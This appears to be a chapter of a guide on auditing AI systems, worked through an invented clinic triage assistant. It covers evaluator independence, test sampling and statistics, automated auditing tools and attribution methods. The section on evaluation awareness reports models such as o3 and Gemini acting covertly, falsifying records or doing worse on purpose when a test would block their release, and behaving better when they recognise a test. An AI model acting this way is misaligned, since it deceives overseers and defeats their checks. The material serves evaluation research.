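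Cryptography can provide stronger evidence. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file, and changing a single weight gives a different hash. The developer can supply the hash of the tested weights, and a secure enclave can sign a statement that identifies its software and gives the hash of the weights it has loaded. If the two hashes match, the enclave is running the tested model. The statement covers only that machine, so the clinic's app would have to check it each time it connected. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular reply came from the weights with that hash, without revealing them, but producing one for a large model takes a great deal of computation.

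The rest of the invented assistant is much easier to check. The auditor can hash the system prompt, the leaflets and the filter rules on the first day of testing, then compare those hashes with hashes of the live versions on the last day.

### Who pays, who can end the work and who may publish

Giving outsiders access is of little use if the audited company can influence their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Payment is the most obvious difficulty. Anthropic would prefer the money to come eventually from a pooled fund or governments, but reportedly neither source exists yet, so it pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluations. Anthropic is also discussing trials in which METR and other nonprofits would use their own funds.

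If clients can cancel an audit before publication, the public record can be misleading even if every published report is honest. Suppose ten clinics commission audits and four cancel theirs after learning of serious faults. The public would see six favourable reports and no sign of the other four audits.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot it ran in those months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which unpublished information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report. Under the pilot's design, a company could leave without the public being told if it had not yet approved any such disclosure, an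 option METR calls silent exit, so readers cannot tell whether any other company took part and left.

The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier agreements that required approval for certain reports. They could remove or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledges was subjective. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made small edits to correct or add information.

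METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which removals to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but it writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

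### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment, desks and access to its internal tools roughly similar to that of its own risk assessment team. 春夏冬 describes this as the highest of three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what the evaluator sees and must approve publication. In the middle tier, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. The highest tier has the same publication rights and adds employee-like access, mainly excluding customer data, legally privileged material and most details of model architecture. The six work under an enforceable contract and apart from the rest of METR, so that confidential information does not spread.

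OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September, but the four agreements that OpenAI announced in November are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary:

- **Apollo Research** will publish two reports on its four claims about subversion.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. It can set its own priorities within that run.
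- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve the staff that Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.
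- **Goodfire**, a company that studies models' internals, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers to monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work and relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

The publication terms determine what an outsider can learn from each arrangement:

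| Arrangement | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can disclose about the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Any unpublished information about itself | Removals that METR judges highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Anthropic and METR | Information in agreed categories, with Anthropic deciding what belongs in them | The access it received, and whether it thinks the removals were justified |
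| OpenAI and Transluce | Intellectual property, other unpublished information, and all results on internal-only models | Access requests that OpenAI declined, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How removals limit its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation, because outsiders cannot test those models themselves. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears unresolved disputes. That might lead the company to fix problems, but the public would have to trust that it had done so.

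Conversations with staff are restricted too. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may report the refusal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo Research, Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees are less likely to raise a concern if the company will hear of the conversation first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to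 speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

### The case that METR cannot check Anthropic

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank supervisors place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR acknowledges some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

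The case also concerns money. METR refuses cash from AI developers but accepts free access to their models, and Gyges values that access in the millions of dollars. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always likely to reach METR but admits to having no proof.

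Gyges also considers METR too small and too weak for the role. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's staff also know that Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic published the terms of the arrangement, which give METR firm publication rights but no power to compel Anthropic to do anything.

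The best reply to Gyges is *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, though it was not written as one. Its author, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could check the reasoning. A company would then find it harder to benefit from choosing a lenient evaluator, because other researchers could see when the evidence did not support the conclusion.

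METR's record partly supports this reply. In October 2026 it published a review of another Anthropic risk report under older terms that allowed Anthropic to block publication. According to 春夏冬, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. It also doubted that Anthropic's method would have reliably detected a high risk, and Anthropic removed nothing from the review. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have written that, but one critical review cannot show how METR would act if its findings threatened a major release.

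Cotra's reply is weaker when the evidence stays secret, as when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers then have to rely on METR's judgement, so its friendships and funding matter again. Gyges is right about authority. Publishing evidence can embarrass a company into changing course, but it would take a law to stop Anthropic from dismissing the evaluators.

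## Testing behaviour

Once access is settled, the auditor chooses which messages to test the assistant on. This choice determines whether the results can give a failure rate or only show that a failure is possible.

### Sampling real conversations

The auditor of the invented clinic assistant can check the version already in use by drawing conversations at random from the logs and reviewing the replies. A new version has no logs yet, but the auditor can replay old conversations with it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this on four of OpenAI's releases in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, the same model checked real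 conversations so the team could compare its forecasts with what happened.

The replays predicted the direction of changes more reliably than the rates themselves. When the rate of a type of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. The worst forecast was of how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, an error it attributes mainly to differences between the replay software and the live service. Averaged over all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the replays did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

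The method regenerates only one reply per conversation, which suits the clinic because its criterion concerns the first reply after a patient mentions emergency symptoms. An outside auditor without access to the logs could replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat would probably suit the clinic less well, because few people write to a general chatbot as they would to their doctor.

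### Targeted cases and the meaning of a clean result

Only 1% of the clinic's conversations mention emergency symptoms, so a random sample mostly tests something else. The auditor can instead build a test set of only emergencies. The advantage is clearest when the assistant passes every test, because a random sample of the same size would probably have included few emergencies.

If the assistant fails in a proportion *p* of emergencies, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher, the auditor would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

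| Test with no failures | Emergencies tested | 95% upper bound | Missed emergencies a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 targeted cases | 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 targeted cases | 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 3,000 random conversations | About 30 | 9.5% | 190 |
| 300,000 random conversations | About 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

Even with a clean result on 3,000 random conversations, the assistant could therefore be missing 190 emergencies a month. The random sample is still useful for testing the clinic's second claim, that false alarms occur in at most one in 100 ordinary conversations. The sample contains about 2,970 ordinary conversations, and 300 without a false alarm would be enough to support the claim.

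The 3,000 targeted cases only just support the claim of fewer than one missed emergency in 1,000. A single failure would raise the bound to 0.16%, and the auditor would then need about 4,750 cases in total to support the claim. Even an assistant that missed one emergency in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would have a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. The clinic may therefore want to pay for a larger test. It should fix the size in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good raises the chance of passing by luck.

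The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real emergencies. If the auditor wrote 100 variations on each of 30 situations, the 3,000 cases might provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones. Drawing real emergencies from the logs is better, but the auditor has to find them first. A keyword search that found 90% of them would miss 200 a month, probably the ones with the most unusual wording, and the bound would not cover those patients.

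### Paired prompts and human red-teaming

An auditor can test whether an attribute affects the replies by sending pairs of messages that differ only in that attribute. For example, the auditor might describe the same chest pain in 500 pairs of messages, once from a 45-year-old man and once from a 45-year-old woman. Suppose the assistant gives both patients the same advice in 480 pairs, advises only the man to call an ambulance in 15, and advises only the woman to do so in 5. If sex made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time. That is reasonable evidence of a difference, though the auditor should repeat the test on new pairs before reporting discrimination.

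Paired tests can also help explain a behaviour. OpenAI gave versions of its o3 model a test and told them it was an evaluation. In one variant, a score above a threshold would prevent the model's release, and in the other, a score below it would. As training went on, o3 reasoned more about being evaluated only in the first variant, where it had a reason to do badly. Without the second variant, the researchers might have attributed the increase to the word "evaluation".

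Both methods depend on the auditor knowing what to vary. Human red-teamers can follow up on a surprise. A nurse testing the clinic assistant might notice that it treats chest pain as less urgent when the patient apologises for bothering anyone, then try the same apology with symptoms of a stroke or an overdose. The auditor could then test pairs of messages with and without an apology, and search the logs to find out how often patients apologise. But red-teamers can also test the wrong things, so their failure to find a problem is weak evidence that none exists.

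### Automated auditors

People can only hold and read so many conversations, so Anthropic built Petri, an open-source tool released in October 2025, to automate much of the work. An auditor model runs a conversation with the target, the model being tested, and a judge model scores the result.

Each test starts from a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation. For the invented clinic, the seed might read, "Play a man of 58 who asks about indigestion after gardening. In your third message, mention that your left arm feels heavy." The auditor model plans the test, fills in the man's circumstances and writes his messages. It can also write the target's system prompt and invent tools and their results. If one approach doesn't work, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. The current version comes with more than 170 seeds and allows 30 turns per conversation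 by default, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

The judge then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy). It cites particular messages to justify each score. The clinic would need to add a dimension for missed emergencies. It would also need to connect Petri to the complete assistant, because an invented system prompt would leave out the rule about leaflets that caused the antacid failure. Version 3 makes such changes easier by separating the auditor from the target. With that version, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to make the tool independent of any AI developer.

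Researchers can also use Petri to change one factor at a time. Anthropic placed models in fictional companies where they found evidence of wrongdoing, and some tried to report it to outsiders. They did so much less often when the researchers removed the instructions that gave them freedom to act. Some models tried to report companies even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. This suggests that they were partly following the pattern of a familiar story.

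Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds with two auditor models, giving 362 transcripts for each target, and had three judges score each transcript. It advises using the scores mainly to compare models, because the absolute values depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. The scores are therefore not failure rates. The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply either, because an auditor that rolls back and tries again is searching for failures, so its conversations are not a random sample of what patients do.

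### When the grader is wrong

Few clinics could pay doctors to read 3,000 replies, so the auditor will probably use a model as a grader too. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and the clinic assistant really fails in 0.5% of emergencies. In 3,000 targeted cases, the expected results are:

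| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Acceptable replies | 30 | 2,955 | 2,985 |
| Total | 42 | 2,958 | 3,000 |

The grader flags 1.4% of the replies, but only 12 of the 42 flags, or 29%, are real failures. An auditor who reported every flag as a failure would tell the clinic to expect 28 missed emergencies a month when the true figure is 10.

An auditor who knows the grader's error rates can use them to correct the estimated failure rate. Subtracting the 1% false alarm rate from the 1.4% flag rate leaves 0.4%, and dividing that by 0.79 (the sensitivity minus the false alarm rate) gives 0.5%. But a small error in the assumed rates can change the result substantially. If the specificity were 98.6% instead of 99%, false alarms alone could account for all the flags, and the corrected failure rate would be zero.

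Having clinicians read all 42 flagged replies is safer and removes the false alarms. They should also read a random sample of the passed replies to look for missed failures, although with only three failures among 2,958 passed replies, they would need to read a great many. The alternative is to measure the grader's sensitivity on replies that clinicians already know are failures. If it caught 40 out of 50 such replies, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 66% and 90%.

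Even if clinicians reject every flag as a false alarm, a grader with 80% sensitivity may have missed real failures. Allowing for these raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to 3/(0.8*n*), or 0.125% for 3,000 cases. That is too high to support the clinic's claim, and the auditor would need 3,750 cases to bring the bound back to 0.1%.

The same problem affects the OpenAI replays. Williams and colleagues used graders the company had already validated, but they used the same graders for both the forecasts and the later measurements. If a grader missed half of all deceptive replies both times, the forecast would still look accurate.

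### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures are too rare for any practical test to find. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which would probably not appear in a replay of one million. A sample with no failures also cannot show how rare such a failure is. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that the result will almost always be zero failures whether the true probability is 10<sup>-10</sup> or 10<sup>-20</sup>.

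*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from tests that a model passes. A message that got a safe reply may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one, called its elicitation probability. The highest elicitation probability in a set of messages tends to rise with the size of the set, and the rise follows a regular pattern that can be extrapolated beyond the test.

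Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 emergency messages. The ten most likely to get a failed reply each have at least a 0.1% chance of one (10<sup>-3</sup>), and the worst has a 1% chance (10<sup>-2</sup>). The exponent shrinks by a third, from −3 to −2, between the worst in 100 and the worst in 1,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 messages will have an exponent of −1.33, a 4.6% chance of failure. The worst of 100,000, about four years of emergencies at the clinic, will have a 13% chance. Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test rather than only two.

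The method was tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer about a serious problem, but too rough to tell whether the clinic misses one emergency in 1,000 or one in 2,000. The forecasts also assume that future messages will resemble the tested ones. Measuring the probabilities is difficult too, because an auditor who sees only text would need thousands of replies to a single message to measure a 0.1% chance.

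Later methods need fewer tests but have other limitations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce a reply of over 1,000 tokens, 10% of those produce over 2,000, and 10% of those produce over 4,000, then 0.1% of all prompts produce over 4,000. At each step the software concentrates on variations of the prompts that got that far, and it can produce an estimate from as few as 200 tests. However, the prompts it generates depend on another model's vocabulary, so the estimates are useful for comparing models but do not predict how often real users will see the behaviour. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the model's activations to guide its search, and the clinic's auditor may not be able to see these.

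An auditor may also want realistic examples of a rare failure in order to study its causes. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared methods for generating them and found none that was both efficient and faithful to the model's normal output, even for behaviours simple enough to detect with a text search.

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the assistant behaves the same way in a test as with patients. It may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

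Most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) standardises this kind of check, with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. But a model that can classify a transcript when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works.

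Models sometimes mention, unprompted, that they may be being tested. OpenAI reports that during part of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned such a test in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that part of the training included no alignment tasks. A model may also recognise a test without saying so. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites testing by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

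Recognition matters to an auditor if it changes behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this by editing o3's reasoning in scenarios that gave it an opportunity for covert actions, such as falsifying a log. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes the two halves of the experiment. In one, the researchers took reasoning that mentioned a test and removed those passages. In the other, they took reasoning that didn't mention a test and inserted such passages from another transcript. Apollo Research reports the results:

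| Change to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Removed mentions of a test | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Inserted mentions of a test | 24.5% | 18.6% |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, and covert actions became more common when they deleted mentions of a test and less common when they inserted them. In these scenarios, o3's rate of covert actions could look about half as high as it would otherwise be if o3 recognised the test. The effect was only partial, since o3 still acted covertly in 13.2% of cases where it had mentioned a test, and inserting such mentions did not lower the rate that far. Hobbhahn suggests that o3 may have had several conflicting goals, or that some awareness of the test remained after the visible passages were deleted.

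Models that recognise a scenario as artificial don't always behave better. Google DeepMind studied scenarios that tempted its Gemini model to act unethically, for example by falsifying patient records before an audit. Gemini misbehaved less than usual when its reasoning described the scenario as a trap or a safety test, but more than usual when it described a puzzle or a role-play. The researchers had not edited the reasoning, so they could not show that these descriptions caused the behaviour. But if recognising an artificial scenario can either reduce or increase misbehaviour, an auditor cannot assume that a model will misbehave at least as often in real use as it did in the test.

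The clinic assistant could perform better in tests than with patients without having any hidden goal. "A 58-year-old male presents with crushing chest pain radiating to the left arm" reads like a medical exam question, and the model has probably seen many such questions with the right answer attached. A patient's message such as "chest feels funny, prob that curry" doesn't resemble those questions. If all 3,000 test messages read like exam questions, the 0.1% bound would not apply to the messages patients write.

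### Making tests more realistic

To remove clues that a model is being tested, Anthropic added a classifier to Petri 2.0 that sends implausible messages back to the auditor model for rewriting, and its researchers rewrote the seeds to include more concrete detail. Together these changes produced a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. They also made opportunities for misbehaviour less conspicuous, and some models missed them. Those models got the same good score as models that noticed the opportunities and did not act on them.

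Counting mentions also misses awareness that the model doesn't express. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) instead showed a judge model one test transcript and one real transcript and asked it to pick out the test. If the two were indistinguishable, the test would pass as real 50% of the time. Petri's coding tests passed as real 4.6% of the time. Giving the auditor model real system prompts, tools and code to work from raised the figure to 32.8%, but did not significantly change the target model's rate of cheating on the coding tasks. Awareness may have had little effect on cheating, or the tests may still have been too easy to recognise.

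Real prompts and tools do little to make a test convincing if the scenario itself is suspicious. In a test where the model could prevent its own shutdown, adding them left the figure near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15%, and adding the real prompts and tools to the new version raised it to only 19.3%. The judge was suspicious even of real conversations if they involved harmful requests. Developers can also try to suppress the model's awareness of being tested by steering its activations, but Hobbhahn worries that any remedy might make this awareness harder to see without reducing it.

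Replaying real conversations avoids most of these clues. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the rates of signs of awareness in replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, far closer than in traditional tests. The clinic is well placed to use this method because it receives 2,000 emergency messages a month, whereas few developers have logs of a model resisting shutdown. Its auditor can replay those messages, spelling mistakes included. For emergencies that no patient has yet reported, such as a reaction to a newly approved drug, the auditor will still have to write the messages and check how easily the model can tell them from real ones.

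## Explaining a single answer: word attributions, prompt edits and stated reasoning

Testing can reveal a plainly wrong answer without showing why the system gave it. Three methods can help explain the answer, and none requires interpreting the model's internal representations. The auditor can score how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, change the input and see whether the answer changes, or read the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

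### Scoring the words of a message

An attribution method gives each word or phrase of the input a number for its contribution to one output. The output must also be a number, so when a system writes free text, the auditor has to choose what to measure. This could be the probability of the next token, the probability of the whole reply, or the share of sampled replies with some property. For the invented clinic assistant, the auditor might use the probability that the reply tells the patient to call an ambulance.

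Suppose a patient who has been sweating since lunch adds two phrases to the message: A, "my chest is tight", and B, "my left arm feels heavy". The system advises calling an ambulance with probability 0.1 with neither phrase, 0.3 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.9 with both.

The simplest method is to delete one phrase at a time. Deleting A lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.2, so A scores 0.7. Deleting B lowers it from 0.9 to 0.3, so B scores 0.6. These scores add up to 1.3, although the two phrases together raised the probability by 0.8. Their combined effect is much larger than the sum of their separate effects, and deletion counts the extra amount twice, once in each score.

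Shapley values avoid the double counting. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players who cooperate. The auditor adds the phrases one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each phrase contributes when it arrives. A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its score is 0.45. B adds 0.1 or 0.6, so its score is 0.35. The total is exactly 0.8. For *n* phrases, the score of phrase *i* is

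φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *v*(*S*) is the output when the message contains only the phrases in the set *S*, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the phrases in *S* come before *i*. A message of 20 phrases has more than a million subsets, so *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods that estimate the scores with less computation.

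LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), also deletes random parts of the input, but it then fits a simple formula to the results. It chooses the weights *w* that minimise

Σ<sub>*z*</sub> π(*z*) [ *f*(*z*) − (*w*<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*z*<sub>*i*</sub>) ]<sup>2</sup>

where *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if version *z* keeps phrase *i* and 0 if not, *f*(*z*) is the system's output, and π(*z*) gives more importance to versions close to the original. The full method also favours formulas that use few words. The weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the phrase's score, and it depends on π. If the auditor gives the full message an importance of 1 and halves it for each missing phrase, A scores 0.53 and B scores 0.43. If all four versions count equally, the scores match the Shapley values.

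| Method | Score for A | Score for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one phrase from the full message | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| Add one phrase to the bare message | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Shapley values | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| LIME, halving the importance for each missing phrase | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.97 |

All four rows are correct calculations from the same four probabilities. The 0.7 is how far the probability would fall if the patient left out the tight chest. The 0.45 is the tight chest's share of the credit, and a reader who took it as a prediction would expect the probability to fall to 0.45 when it would fall to 0.2.

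These methods need only black-box access. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs the model's gradients. The auditor chooses a baseline *x*′, such as a row of blank tokens, and moves from it to the real input *x* in small steps, adding up the gradient along the way:

IG<sub>*i*</sub> = (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*i*</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*<sub>*i*</sub> dα

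Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is one of the numbers that represent a token, and a word's score is the sum of the scores for its numbers. Like Shapley values, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. The scores therefore depend on the choice of baseline.

Attention weights are tempting because the model computes them anyway. In each layer, a language model decides how much information to bring into token *i* from each token *j* that it can see. The weight is

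α<sub>*ij*</sub> = exp(*q*<sub>*i*</sub>·*k*<sub>*j*</sub>/√*d*) / Σ<sub>*m*</sub> exp(*q*<sub>*i*</sub>·*k*<sub>*m*</sub>/√*d*)

where *q*<sub>*i*</sub> and *k*<sub>*j*</sub> are lists of *d* numbers that the model computes for the two tokens. A large weight means that the model brought in a lot from token *j*, but later layers may ignore it. There are also too many weights to read directly. A model with 60 layers, each with 64 sets of weights, has 3,840 weights for every pair of tokens. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that they could often replace a text classifier's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that the existence of other weights doesn't prove the original ones uninformative.

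### How attributions fail

Much of the evidence against attribution methods predates today's chatbots. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. A map that reflects what the model learned should change drastically. Maps from plain gradients did, but those from a popular variant called guided backpropagation barely changed. The guided backpropagation maps mostly traced the edges in the picture, which is why they had looked convincing.

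A system's owner can also manipulate these explanations. LIME and SHAP test a model with altered inputs, many of which look unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that detected these altered inputs. One classified real people by race but altered records by an irrelevant feature. The explanations then tended to rank the irrelevant feature as most important and hide the role of race, although the technique worked less well against SHAP than LIME.

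A language system could produce the same error without anyone intending it. If LIME deletes half the words from a patient's message, the clinic assistant may reply that it doesn't understand. The scores would then partly reflect how the assistant handles garbled text, which does little to explain its reply to the original message.

Different methods may give auditors conflicting explanations of the same answer. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and found that most had faced such conflicts in their work. They had no principled way to resolve them, and often relied on a favourite method or on whichever explanation matched their intuition. An auditor who does the same can end up presenting a prior belief as a finding.

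*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for model classes as flexible as neural networks, any attribution method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, including predicting how the output responds to a small change in the input. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

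For example, suppose the probability of ambulance advice is 0.1 when a patient reports no pain and 0.6 when the patient reports three hours of it, and nothing else differs. A complete method has to give the three hours a score of 0.5. One model might raise the probability to 0.8 at four hours, while another lowers it to 0.4 because it treats long-lasting pain as less urgent. The score is 0.5 for both models, so the auditor can't use it to tell which one the clinic has. Asking each model about four hours of pain would distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that once someone has stated exactly what they want to know, querying the model repeatedly can work better than a more complex attribution method.

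Newer work on large language models has improved the methods by checking them against such queries. *SPEX* (2025), by Kang, Butler and colleagues, looks for combinations of input parts as well as single parts, and handles inputs of about 1,000 parts. On long inputs, it reconstructed how the model's output changed when parts were missing up to 20% better than methods that only score parts separately. In the clinic example, 0.5 of the 0.8 rise in probability comes from the combination of the tight chest and the heavy arm, which the separate scores of 0.45 and 0.35 don't show.

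Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) made a similar correction to attention in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They measured how removing parts of the context changed a model's output, then learned which sets of attention weights predicted those changes. The resulting scores performed about as well as methods that need many deletions for every answer, and took much less computation. An auditor could use them to find which of 40 retrieved passages probably mattered. Because the scores only predict the effect of a deletion, it makes sense to check an important finding by deleting the passage itself.

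### Editing the prompt and asking again

In a prompt edit, the auditor changes one feature of a single message, samples many replies to each version under the same settings, and compares how often the behaviour occurs. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used such edits to explain why a model misread a short piece of code. Renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the number of misreadings from 26 in 30 responses to one.

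Editing the prompt can test an attribution. In the hypothetical clinic, the assistant advised a patient who wrote "burning in my chest since I climbed the stairs" to take an antacid. Suppose an attribution tool gives "burning" the highest score and "since I climbed the stairs" a score near zero. If the scores reflect what drives the answer, replacing "burning" should make antacid advice much rarer, and deleting "since I climbed the stairs" should make little difference. The auditor samples 100 replies to each version of the message. The assistant advises an antacid in 82 replies to the original, 85 replies to the version without the stairs, and 6 replies to the version with "pressure" in place of "burning".

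The attribution has passed, and the auditor might conclude that the model misunderstands the word "burning". That would be a mistake, because the edit was confounded: it changed two things at once. The new word also changed the search, so retrieval supplied a leaflet about chest pain instead of the one about heartburn. To separate the two, the auditor has to fix the leaflet by hand and vary the word:

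| Patient's word | Leaflet in the model's input | Antacid advice in 100 replies |
|---|---|---|
| burning | heartburn | 82 |
| pressure | chest pain | 6 |
| pressure | heartburn | 78 |
| burning | chest pain | 9 |

The model's advice follows the leaflet it receives, and the patient's word matters mainly because it determines which leaflet that is. The clinic should therefore fix its retrieval and has no reason to ask the developer for a different model. An auditor who could only type messages into the patients' app would have seen just the first two rows.

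The table doesn't rule out a direct effect of the word. With 100 replies in each row, the difference between 82 and 78 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a direct effect of 15 points is still possible. More replies would narrow the range.

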